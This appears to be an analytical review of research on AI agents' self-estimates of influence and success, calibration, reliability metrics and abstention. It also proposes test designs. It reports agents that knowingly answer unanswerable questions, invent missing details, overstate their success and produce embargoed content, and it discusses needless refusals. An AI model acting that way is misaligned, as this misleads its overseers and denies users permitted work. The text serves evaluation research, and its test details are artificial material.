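With 40 rounds of each kind in random order, the tester can make the observed frequencies match these figures exactly, so an agent can't be wrong just through bad luck. An agent that judged its influence by how often the line rose overall would give its highest estimate in the second condition, where it has no influence.

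In the main version, the task tells the agent in which rounds to send the command, so every agent sees equally good evidence. Afterwards the agent answers the two frequency questions and rates its influence directly on a scale from −100 to +100.

A fresh copy of the model should answer the same questions about the same record, with the commands attributed to another program. If the copy also overrates those commands, the model is failing to compare the two frequencies, as seems to have happened with the medicines. Existing studies can't distinguish this failure from a tendency to overrate one's own actions in particular.

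The tester can reproduce the error behind the 2026 incidents by giving false instructions, and the error does no harm because the chart controls nothing. In some runs of the high-influence condition, the tester would first tell the agent that the command is disconnected, and in some runs of the zero condition, that it works. After 80 rounds, the agent should have enough evidence to tell whether the command works. In the high-influence condition, the line rises 34 times in 40 after a command and twice in 40 without one, a difference of about seven standard errors. An agent that still answers "none" is trusting what it was told over what it has seen.

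Current agents may find this too easy, because they can write a few lines of code to count the rises. A harder version would give the agent a job in which it had to think of making the comparison itself. For example, it might have to keep a simulated website online for a day. It would have a restart command, and the site would also have an automatic restart that the agent could discover. Nothing would prompt the agent to wait and see whether the site recovered without its help. At the end, the tester would ask how much difference the agent's restarts made. An agent that never waited would have no basis for a precise answer and should say so.

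Each condition needs repeated runs, with the rounds in a different order each time. If an agent's answers vary with a standard deviation of 15 points between runs, the average over 30 runs has a margin of error of about ±5 points. That is precise enough to distinguish an agent that rates its influence over a disconnected command at 20 points from one that rates it at zero.

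## Testing whether better estimates go with better performance

Nobody appears to have published a study that asks AI agents how much influence they had and then checks whether their answers predict their reliability, so the question raised by the trader study is still open for AI. Research on predicted success offers partial, mixed evidence. In one experiment, some models earned more after they became choosier about which jobs to accept. But in a study of 15 models, those with better predictions were not clearly more consistent or robust.

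### The closest studies

Song and colleagues found that their empowerment measure usually rose with task performance. They estimated influence from records of what the agents did, without asking the agents about it. An agent can have a lot of influence and still misjudge it badly.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked models to rate themselves using questions from appraisal theory, a psychological account of how people size up a situation. They asked about effort, understanding, ability, pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to goals, but not about perceived control, which the theory also covers. Adding effort ratings to the model's confidence improved predictions of failure, so adding a rating of control might conceivably do so too. Including that question in a study like this one would take very little extra work.

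*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) is the best template for such a test. Jia measured whether a model's choices changed when the information that ought to decide them changed, and stayed the same when irrelevant details changed. Six models then had to name the files that needed fixing for each of 300 software bug reports. A statistical baseline that used the model's identity, its stated confidence and several other signals predicted whether a model's top three guesses would include a correct file, with an AUROC of 0.873. Adding Jia's measure raised this to 0.935.

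Jia's measure is not a self-estimate, and naming the right file is only the first step in fixing a bug. But the same comparison would show whether self-estimated influence adds any predictive value.

### Forecasts on 1,140 coding tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut ran three experiments on how models predict their own success. In the simplest, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks in a single attempt, and separately attempted the tasks. The researchers warned the models that failing a task after predicting success would be a very serious mistake.

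Every model overestimated its success rate, but most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to tell the two apart better. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend, and several of their models told the two apart better than most Claude models did. Greater programming ability therefore did not generally go with more accurate predictions of success.

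The researchers switched off the models' hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise solve the task while thinking about its forecast. This may have made the forecasts worse than they would be in normal use. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so their levels of overconfidence may not apply to current models.

### Contracts worth a dollar

The second experiment tested whether models could use their forecasts to make money. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one coding task. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. The model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined the contract. If it accepted, it wrote the code and saw the result, which was still visible at the next offer.

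The researchers chose the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Each of the nine contracts could be solvable or unsolvable, which gives 2⁹ = 512 patterns, and every model worked through all of them. Two models came out after the researchers had built this set, so for those two they replaced any task that no longer met these criteria.

Half the contracts were therefore solvable for every model, and differences in coding ability shouldn't explain why one model earned more than another. The trader task had the same advantage. But the experiment left out the 676 tasks on which the models' results differed. Those probably include many whose outcomes are hard to predict, so the models may be worse at telling which tasks they can solve in ordinary work.

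The average profit per contract depends on two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of solvable contracts that the model accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of unsolvable ones that it accepts:

profit = 0.5 × (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

A model that accepts everything has rates of 1 and 1, so it earns nothing on average. A model that declines everything or flips a coin also earns nothing on average. A perfect forecaster earns 50 cents per contract.

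The table gives the average profit in cents for models with different levels of discrimination. The profits are calculated on the assumption that a model's confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for solvable and unsolvable contracts, and that the model accepts the contracts it is most confident about.

| Contracts accepted | AUROC 0.5 | AUROC 0.6 | AUROC 0.7 | AUROC 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
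| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 50% | 0 | 7 | 14 | 50 |
| 5% | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

A model with an AUROC of 0.7 can more than quadruple its profit by accepting half the contracts instead of 95%, without getting any better at telling good contracts from bad ones. A model with an AUROC of 0.5 gains nothing by refusing more, because it is as likely to turn down a good contract as a bad one.

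Barkan and colleagues found that the models that did well increased their profit mainly by accepting fewer contracts. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cut its acceptance rate to about half, and its profit rose although its discrimination did not improve. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, with only slight gains in discrimination. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and earned roughly nothing.

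All the models still predicted success more than half the time on average, even after failing half their earlier contracts. Their acceptance rates fell much further than their estimates because they were risk-averse and accepted only contracts they rated clearly better than even odds. Suppose a model accepts only contracts it rates above 70%, and most of its estimates lie between 70% and 80%. Lowering every estimate by 10 points would make it refuse most contracts.

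It is unclear how much the models learned from experience. All the models had the same instructions to treat accepting a contract and failing as a sign of overconfidence, and to be more careful afterwards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have followed that advice more closely than GPT-4.1. A model also learned nothing about its ability from contracts it declined.

With even odds and equal stakes, a model gains nothing on average by simply declining more contracts. If a failure cost $3 instead of $1, a model that accepted everything would lose an average of $1 per contract offered, while one that accepted half at random would lose only 50 cents. The cautious model would do better without knowing anything about the contracts. Where failures are expensive, a link between low estimates and good results could therefore reflect modesty alone.

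More accurate estimates don't always bring more profit either. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) notes that forecasters whose predictions are on average better than the market's routinely fail to make money from them. It shows that a particular way of betting turns this advantage into expected profit if the market is liquid enough. A test that measures only earnings can therefore miss good judgment that an agent fails to use.

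### Estimates during longer tasks

The third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a real problem in existing software. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic could each make up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding, and they made a final estimate after submitting their work. Barkan and colleagues told the models that the quality of these estimates mattered, not whether they completed the task.

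All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, substantially reduced its overconfidence. Just four of the ten models had final estimates that separated successes from failures significantly better than their estimates after the first call. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

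The Sonnet models' discrimination rose early in a task and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would eventually solve, which separated these from the rest. But it also rose gradually on the tasks they would fail, until it was again similar for both groups. A supervisor relying on their estimates would have done better to ask early than late, although several of these models improved again when they assessed their finished work.

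Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite, with average confidence falling as runs went on. They asked fresh copies of the models to judge the runs, while Barkan and colleagues asked the agents doing the work. An agent may come to favor its own approach in a way that a fresh copy doesn't, but the studies also used different models, tasks and questions.

### Reliability scores for 15 models

Success at a task is only part of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the other parts for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used only the 26 tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors.

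Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of data and tools, and made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and another model looked for rule violations such as wrong refunds. Twelve metrics summarise the results:

| Part of reliability | Metrics |
|---|---|
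| Consistency | Same outcome, same kinds of action, same order of actions, similar use of resources |
| Robustness | Performance after tool failures, format changes and rewording |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, how severe the violations are |

The score for consistent outcomes is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds every time or fails every time. Four successes in five runs give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

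Newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Outcome consistency remained low, meaning that agents that could solve a task often failed to do so again. Most handled tool failures and changed formats well, but some struggled when the instructions were reworded.

Calibration improved noticeably across generations, particularly among Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and it got worse in some of the newest models. The τ-bench trend needs caution because most models' confidence there was still no better than chance at distinguishing tasks they completed correctly from tasks they failed. With only 26 tasks, an AUROC of 0.65 from a single run has a margin of error of roughly ±0.2. Repeated runs reduce this uncertainty only somewhat, because they use the same tasks.

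Scores also depend heavily on the kind of work. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other, so a company could reach quite different conclusions about the same agent depending on which test it used.

### What the published scores show

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes every agent's scores, averaged over the two benchmarks, so readers can check whether agents with better predictions are more reliable in other ways. The scores are fairly trustworthy because the researchers blocked several ways agents could look up the GAIA answers. They also corrected an earlier formula that gave any task with mixed outcomes a consistency score of zero.

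The correlations below use those scores. "Predictability" is the main predictability score, 1 minus the Brier score, and "adjusted" means after accounting for differences in accuracy.

| Correlation with | Predictability | Predictability, adjusted | Discrimination | Discrimination, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.42 | −0.27 | 0.23 | −0.08 |
| Robustness | 0.29 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 |
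| Safety | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.04 |

Agents with better predictability scores tended to be more consistent, but the correlation of 0.42 among 15 agents has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.12 to 0.77. Adjusting for accuracy eliminates or reverses the relationship, and none of the adjusted figures is statistically significant.

Safety shows the strongest relationship. Much of it probably reflects capability, because wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations on τ-bench, and an agent that gets a refund wrong has usually also failed the task. The adjusted correlation of 0.40 might be real, but it is too uncertain to rely on. The adjusted correlation for discrimination is close to zero.

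### Four ways to find a misleading correlation

A researcher could easily report a much stronger result from the same kind of data by using a measure that includes the success rate. Overconfidence, for example, is average predicted success minus the actual success rate, so it goes up when an agent fails more often and its predictions stay the same. Suppose three agents all predict 80% on every task and succeed 20%, 50% and 80% of the time. Their overconfidence is 60, 30 and 0 points, which correlates perfectly with their failure rates even though their predictions were identical. If average predictions varied across agents as much as success rates did but were unrelated to them, overconfidence and success would still have a correlation of about −0.71.

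The Brier score has a similar problem. An agent that always says 90% would get a predictability score of 0.79 if it were as accurate as the top agent in Princeton's table, and 0.32 if it were as accurate as the bottom one. Those two agents actually scored 0.84 and 0.43. Most of the gap between them could therefore arise without any difference in self-knowledge, so the 0.93 correlation between predictability and accuracy is unsurprising.

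Measuring overconfidence on one set of tasks and success on another helps only a little, because agents that fail at the first set will often fail at the second. It is better to measure overconfidence on a task where skill doesn't change the right answer, such as the traders' chart or the dollar contracts.

Circularity creates another spurious result. Rabanser and colleagues define overall reliability as the average of consistency, predictability and robustness:

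reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

The correlation of 0.93 between predictability and this score is weak support for using self-estimates, because predictability is one of the score's three parts and varies about three times as much between agents as either of the others. Even if the parts were completely unrelated, the correlation would be about 0.90. The score is reasonable for describing an agent, but a study of whether good estimates predict reliability has to leave predictability out of the score.

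General capability can also produce a correlation, if stronger models are better both at their tasks and at judging themselves. But more accurate models don't always judge themselves better. *BAS* (2026) tested 12 models on factual, medical and mathematical questions and found that one open model was less accurate than Llama 3.3 but gave substantially more reliable confidence estimates.

Adjusting for accuracy is an imperfect remedy because accuracy and consistency aren't linearly related. The weakest agent in Princeton's table succeeded on 17% of tasks but scored 0.80 for consistent outcomes because it failed so regularly. An agent that succeeded on half its tasks scored 0.55. A larger study could instead compare agents of similar accuracy.

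The remaining problem is that 15 agents is a small sample. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with about 0.19 for the 107 traders. If the true correlation were 0.28, a study of 15 agents would detect it only about 17% of the time. Any significant correlation in the right direction would also be at least about 1.8 times the true one, because a smaller correlation would not be significant.

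Even a count of 15 overstates the independent evidence. All the models come from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and GPT-5.2 appears twice with different reasoning settings. Models from one company often share training data and methods, so they are likely to assess themselves in similar ways.

### Comparing agents and comparing tasks

A low estimate can be a good sign when comparing agents and a bad sign when comparing tasks. In this made-up example, each agent predicts its success on easy and hard tasks:

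| Agent | Easy tasks: predicted | Easy tasks: actual | Hard tasks: predicted | Hard tasks: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 95% | 70% | 85% | 40% |
| Moderate | 80% | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Cautious | 60% | 90% | 40% | 60% |

The cautious agent gives the lowest estimates and succeeds most often, so a company choosing among the three should prefer it. But each agent succeeds more often on the tasks it gives higher estimates. Once the company has chosen the cautious agent, it should worry more about a task the agent rates at 40% than one the agent rates at 60%.

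The trader study compared people, but most of the evidence on AI compares one model's tasks with each other. This includes Bhattacharyya and colleagues' results and all of Barkan and colleagues' AUROC figures. These results can help a supervisor decide which tasks to check, but they don't show that an agent with better estimates is a better agent overall. The dollar contracts let us compare models, but only on their earnings within the experiment.

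Differences in task difficulty can also make an agent's estimates look more impressive than they are. The agent may get a good AUROC just by identifying which tasks are hard for everyone, and a person could often do the same.

### A study that could answer the question

The experiment outlined at the start measures influence estimates first and reliability later. It could use customer support agents, because they handle many requests and many of their failures come to light within weeks.

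Before deployment, each agent would do the chart task described earlier. The researchers would record the average size of its errors as a measure of accuracy and the average level of its answers as a measure of modesty. Including both measures in the analysis would show which of them is associated with reliability.

Repeated runs of the chart task matter here too, because if half the variation in a score is noise, a true correlation of 0.4 will show up as about 0.28.

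For the deployment stage, the older field of reliability engineering offers useful rules. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence that matches both. The support company might count wrong refunds, privacy breaches, unauthorised account changes and reopened tickets as failures. A justified decision to hand a ticket to a person should count as reliable behaviour.

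The company would assign tickets to agents at random, so that no agent gets easier work. Staff who don't know the chart scores would judge failures and their severity, and check risky actions before they take effect. An action that staff stop should still count against the agent, since it would otherwise have caused harm.

Failures need to be divided by the amount of work, such as the number of tickets or tool calls, or agents that do more work will look less reliable. An agent that fails seriously on 1% of tickets would have about 30 serious failures in 3,000 tickets, and its measured rate would usually fall between 0.6% and 1.4%. With 300 tickets it would have about three, and most differences between agents would be hard to distinguish from chance.

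Pan and colleagues also stress that evidence may stop being valid when the model, instructions or tools change, so the company should keep each agent's configuration fixed during the study. If the company has to update an agent, it should repeat the chart task and start a new record for the updated agent.

Consistency and robustness are hard to measure with live customers, who can't submit the same request five times. The researchers could rerun a sample of tickets in a simulated copy of the system, with reworded requests and occasional tool failures. They should report these results separately from the deployment failures.

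The researchers would first predict an agent's failures from its capability scores, its predictions of success and the accuracy of those predictions on other tasks. They would then add the chart scores and check whether failures became easier to predict in models left out of the fitting. They should choose the analysis in advance, because with twelve reliability metrics and several ways to score an estimate, they could easily find a relationship by chance.

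Finding enough agents would be the hardest part. A study would need about 98 independent agents to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.28. A company could create 100 by giving 20 models five sets of instructions and tools each, but agents built on the same model would resemble one another. If the shared model accounted for 60% of the variation in both the chart scores and reliability, the 100 agents would provide only about as much information as 41 independent ones. Several companies would probably have to pool their results.

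The same study could compare an agent's performance across types of ticket, using fewer agents but more tickets. The agent would answer the two frequency questions for each type, and researchers would measure its true influence by randomly assigning some low-risk tickets. They could then check whether the agent made more serious mistakes on the types where it misjudged its influence, after adjusting for how difficult other agents found those types.

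## Whether an accurate estimate leads an agent to abstain

An agent that accurately judges its chances or its influence is no safer if it ignores that judgment when it acts. In several studies, language models showed signs of recognising that a question had no good answer but answered it anyway. They did this far less often when they had to say whether the question had a good answer before deciding whether to answer it. These studies covered answers, forecasts and predicted success, and none asked about influence.

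### Missing information and unpredictable outcomes

An agent can have two different reasons to hold back. If someone asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight, the agent can get the answer by asking one question. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty epistemic. Nobody knows whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days, and an agent asked to predict it can't find out by searching. Statisticians call this kind aleatoric.

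When information is missing, the agent should look for it or ask, and abstain if neither works. When the outcome is unpredictable, the agent should say so and stop searching, though it can still give a probability if someone needs one. For a shop that has to order umbrellas ten days ahead, "it rains on about 30% of days at this time of year" is more useful than a refusal.

### Tests with missing information

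*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some lacked details, rested on a false premise, were ambiguous or depended on opinion, and others concerned recent events or things nobody knows. The researchers made maths problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

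The models usually recognised questions with no known answer but struggled with the other kinds. Size made almost no difference among Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters. Training models to reason at length lowered abstention by 24% on average, even though it made them better at solvable problems. That figure comes from only two reasoning models, but the researchers compared each with the ordinary model it was built from, so differences in earlier training can't explain the drop. The reasoning models often wrote down doubts while working and then gave a definite answer, sometimes after making up the missing details.

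Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 mostly newer models as agents that could send messages, edit files and make bookings in simulated environments. Each of the 263 tasks came in two versions that differed in one detail. In one version the agent should act, and in the other it should refuse or ask for clarification. The best agent handled both versions correctly in only 59.5% of tasks. On average, agents were correct on 80.6% of the versions where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should refuse or ask.

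Lack of information explains only some of these failures. When the reason to stop emerged during the task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen it in a tool result. The agents may not always have understood what they saw, but in one case GPT-5.4 repeated a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content. The agents also refused tasks that would change something, and so could do damage, only slightly more often (63.0%) than tasks that only asked for information (62.0%).

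*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often fail to abstain. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly ten open models favoured answering before they wrote their first word. This measure separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable ones.

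That 27% could arise even if the models made full use of the signal. If the leanings follow two bell curves of equal width, a signal with an AUROC of 0.81 misjudges about 27% of unanswerable questions even with the cut-off midway between the groups. But when Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the internal components behind the leaning, its decisions were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own, so the models did contain useful information that was not reaching their decisions.

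### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that models keep guessing because tests reward it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right expects 0.2 points from guessing and none from abstaining. To maximize its score, it should therefore always guess, however accurately it estimates its chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, including SWE-bench, grade this way.

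Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, then:

expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, the formula from Kalai and colleagues gives a penalty of 3 points, although they print 2.

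| Chance of being right | Guessing, no penalty | Guessing, 3-point penalty | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

Training experiments support the argument. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that scores an admission of uncertainty as highly as a correct answer. After training with this reward, Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of the questions in a trivia test, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Wrong answers fell from roughly three-quarters of all questions to about 27%, with only a small loss of correct answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can substantially reduce errors without greatly harming performance.

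Incentives can explain why a model tends to guess, but they less easily explain why it declines to answer a plain question and then answers the same question when someone adds a table of figures.

### Market forecasts that nobody can make

Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models to act as an analyst whose client wants to know whether a price will be higher in ten trading days. A model could give its best guess with a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal told the models that a search could not return future events. All 40 cases fell after the models' training data ended, and the price rose in half of them.

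| What the model saw | How often it made a call |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 6.5% |
| The current price and one earlier price | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

The panel listed standard statistics calculated from past prices and trading volumes, which are almost useless for predicting which way a price will move next. The resulting forecasts had a Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

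In a second experiment, with 24 combinations of asset and date, Aggarwal replaced the numbers on the panel with values from the same asset's past. Models made a call 37.6% of the time with real panels, 36.8% with wholly invented ones and 24.5% in the comparison condition. Aggarwal describes that condition as having no panel, but according to the methods section it included a short, genuine one with the price, its seven-day change and two other indicators. The 24.5% therefore can't be compared with the 6.5% for a bare question.

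The similar results for real and invented panels are not very surprising. Aggarwal made the invented numbers consistent with one another, and the models had no way to check them, so a model that reacts to what a panel displays should react to both kinds about equally. The experiment still shows that a convincing panel is enough to prompt a model to make a call, whether or not its numbers are true.

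The averages also hide large differences between models. The three Claude models made a call 1.4% of the time with the short panel and 40.3% with either full panel. Four other models never made a call, although most of one model's responses were unreadable. Another three almost always made one, and two responded weakly.

Aggarwal found the same general pattern with other kinds of question:

| Subject | Only the question | A little data | Fuller panel |
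|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency prices | 9.4% | 22.6% | 34.7% |
| Sports results | 4.2% | 29.2% | 36.8% |
| Rain ten days ahead | 9.1% | 5.6% | 55.7% |

The weather questions showed the largest rise but are the weakest evidence. Their panels included a rain probability from real forecasting models, which have some skill even ten days ahead. A model that read "24%" and answered 24% may have been right to do so, but Aggarwal counted it as a failure. Aggarwal also had no outcomes for the weather or sports questions, so could not check how predictable they were.

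How often a model abstained on one set of questions poorly predicted how often it abstained on another. Claude Opus 4.8 made a call on 12.5% of the full panels in the second experiment but on 86.1% of the fuller panels in these three subjects. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were 45.8% and zero.

### Whether the models' beliefs changed

Aggarwal concludes that the panel changed the models' actions but barely changed their probability estimates. Between the bare question and the full panel, the share of calls rose by 48 percentage points, while the average stated probability moved only from 4.7 to 7.7 points away from 50%.

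The design can't fully support that conclusion, because models were asked for a probability only if they had chosen to make a call. They made a call in about 31 of 480 decisions with no data, compared with about 260 with the full panel. Nobody knows whether seeing the panel would have changed the probability that models would have given when they declined.

Most of the forecasts were also mild. Only 7.5% of responses to the full panel gave a probability at least 15 points away from 50%. Even so, the forecasts were misleading. When models gave a 55% to 65% probability that the price would rise, it rose only 35.3% of the time. That could be bad luck, since there were only 40 cases and the models usually agreed with one another. If many of those cases fell in the same few weeks, a single market reversal could account for the result.

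### Judging the question first

Calls with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 10.2% when an added paragraph told models to classify the question as knowable or unknowable before acting. An instruction of similar length to be thorough and diligent reduced calls only to 47.6%, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the drop.

With the full panel, the models classified the question as unknowable 90% of the time. Across the bare and full-panel conditions, they made a call in only 0.4% of the cases they had classified that way. For the full panel alone the figure was 0.9%, so nearly all the remaining calls came from the 10% of cases they had not classified as unknowable. The models almost always acted on the judgment they had written down, even when it was wrong.

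It is less clear that the models had already made this judgment and were ignoring it. In pilot runs, Aggarwal found that mentioning a coin flip, or offering "unknowable" as an option, suppressed the effect of the panel. The instruction may therefore have led the models to make a judgment they would otherwise have skipped, though the remedy for someone designing an agent is the same in either case.

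### Training a small model to decline

Aggarwal also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unpredictable cases included an impressive but useless panel. Aggarwal matched these with cases whose panel settled the question, so the model could not succeed by declining whenever it saw a panel.

Afterwards, the agent made no calls on the original 40 market cases, whatever evidence it saw. With so few cases, its true rate of making calls could still be as high as about 9%. When it saw two prices, it chose a web search instead of declining in 27 of the 40 cases, although no search could have helped.

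Aggarwal tested whether the model had simply learned to decline questions about the future. It declined none of the 48 questions about the future that it could work out, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now would ring before the hour. But it declined all 54 questions about hidden facts in the present, such as the result of a die already rolled and covered.

The training was much less dependable when the response format changed. When asked for only a decision and a probability, with no reasoning, the trained models often chose a pointless web search over declining, and some refused questions they could have answered. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% to 46–78%. One model, trained on a slightly smaller set of cases, gave a prediction with a probability on all 48 cryptocurrency and weather questions that had the fuller panel.

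Aggarwal's explanation is that the training works only when the format leaves the model room to reason, but the data don't quite fit. In the prompt for the original 40 cases, the model gives its one sentence of reasoning after its decision, so the reasoning can't have informed the decision. The model from one training run also still separated the two kinds of question well with no reasoning at all. An unfamiliar format may be part of the problem. Anyone who trains an agent to abstain should therefore test it in the exact format it will use when deployed.

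### When an agent acts against what it knows

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied a simpler setting where the right move is always known. The model gpt-oss-20b moved through a maze drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers recorded 3,194 decisions. They estimated the model's belief about its situation from its internal activity and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. They then calculated:

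belief-action gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

Both values are averages over the positions the model might believe it is in. A gap of zero means the move was the best one given that belief, even if the belief was wrong.

The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The researchers' accuracy in reading its exact position from its internal activity fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. This suggests that reasoning improved how the model used its information, not the information itself. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. The larger gap before reasoning could partly reflect a poorer estimate of what the model valued.

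The simplest examples don't involve such estimates. In three cases the model walked into a wall even though it correctly said, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. The separate question may have brought out information that the model had not used when it moved. But Okcu and colleagues also tracked 682 changes in the model's preferred move during its reasoning, and only 14 of them (2.1%) coincided with a change in whether its answers about its surroundings were correct. Most of these changes therefore didn't come from correcting a mistake about the maze.

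The model's written text strongly affected its choice. When the researchers added a sentence saying that its second-choice move was correct, the model switched to that move every time if its preference for the move it would otherwise have made was below 70%. It switched in 62.5% of cases even when that preference was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time. Directly editing the model's internal activity towards a target move worked in 3.6% of cases, no better than a random edit.

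Internal beliefs can have more influence in other tasks. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) strengthened one of two competing answers inside two larger models, which changed the final answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases. The questions were about facts and the meaning of pronouns, so the choice followed almost directly from the belief, whereas deciding whether to act also requires weighing what might go wrong.

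### Why decisions about contracts looked rational

These results seem to conflict with *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, in which models accepted or declined paid coding contracts roughly as their estimates of success would justify. In Aggarwal's study, the decisions changed a great deal while the estimates hardly did.

The studies' designs probably explain much of the difference. Barkan and colleagues stated the payoffs and asked for an estimate on every contract, including those the model declined. Aggarwal asked for the decision first and set no payoffs. Without payoffs, it is hard to say that making a 55% call was irrational. Under the contract rules, with $1 to gain or lose, accepting a contract with a 55% chance of success would earn 10 cents on average, which is better than declining.

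The standard of rationality was also fairly lenient. Barkan and colleagues inferred each model's attitude to risk from its decisions, then checked whether those same decisions were consistent with it. A model could pass this test by being consistent and still take more risk than its owner would like.

Under Aggarwal's classification instruction, the calls mostly disappeared even though the models and panels stayed the same, which suggests that the order of the questions matters. But nobody has varied the order and the payoffs separately. A tester could do so with four versions of one prompt, which would place the estimate before or after the decision and either state the payoffs or omit them. Every version should ask for the estimate even when the agent declines.

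### Asking for the estimate before the decision

Until someone runs that experiment, the sensible rule is to have the agent write down its estimate before every decision. The prompt should state what success, failure and doing nothing are worth.

For an action, the relevant estimate is usually influence. The support agent from earlier sections has an influence of only 5 percentage points. Suppose a resolved ticket is worth $10 to the company and each reply costs $1, including the occasional mistake. The average gain from replying is:

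0.05 × $10 − $1 = −$0.50

The agent should leave the ticket alone, even though its predicted success is 80%. The threshold rule of Kalai and colleagues would allow a reply at any threshold below 80%, because it scores abstaining as zero. A zero makes sense for an unanswered exam question, but a ticket may be resolved without the agent's help.

Even when an agent gives its estimate before acting, the estimate may not affect its decision. In the maze, the model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through its reasoning, so an estimate written at the end could just be a justification for a choice already made. Asking before the agent starts weighing its options is safer. A tester can also replace the agent's estimate with a much higher or lower one in some simulated runs. If the agent acts just as often, its decision doesn't depend on the estimate.

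### Checking for needless refusals

Any change that makes an agent abstain more may also make it refuse work it should do. Paired tasks like those of Liu and colleagues can detect this, because an agent that always refuses or always acts gets no pair right. An agent that acts at random with probability p gets p(1 − p) of the pairs right, which is at most 25%.

The paired score still doesn't show which mistake an agent makes. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly the same paired score, at 59.5% and 59.4%. Gemini passed 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and 65.4% of those it should have declined, while Opus passed 76.5% and 79.0%. Suppose an agent should do 95 of every 100 tasks and decline the other five. At these rates, Opus would fail about 22 of the 95 and Gemini about nine. Of the five they should decline, Opus would get about one wrong and Gemini about two. Which agent is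 better depends on how harmful a wrong action is compared with a task left undone.

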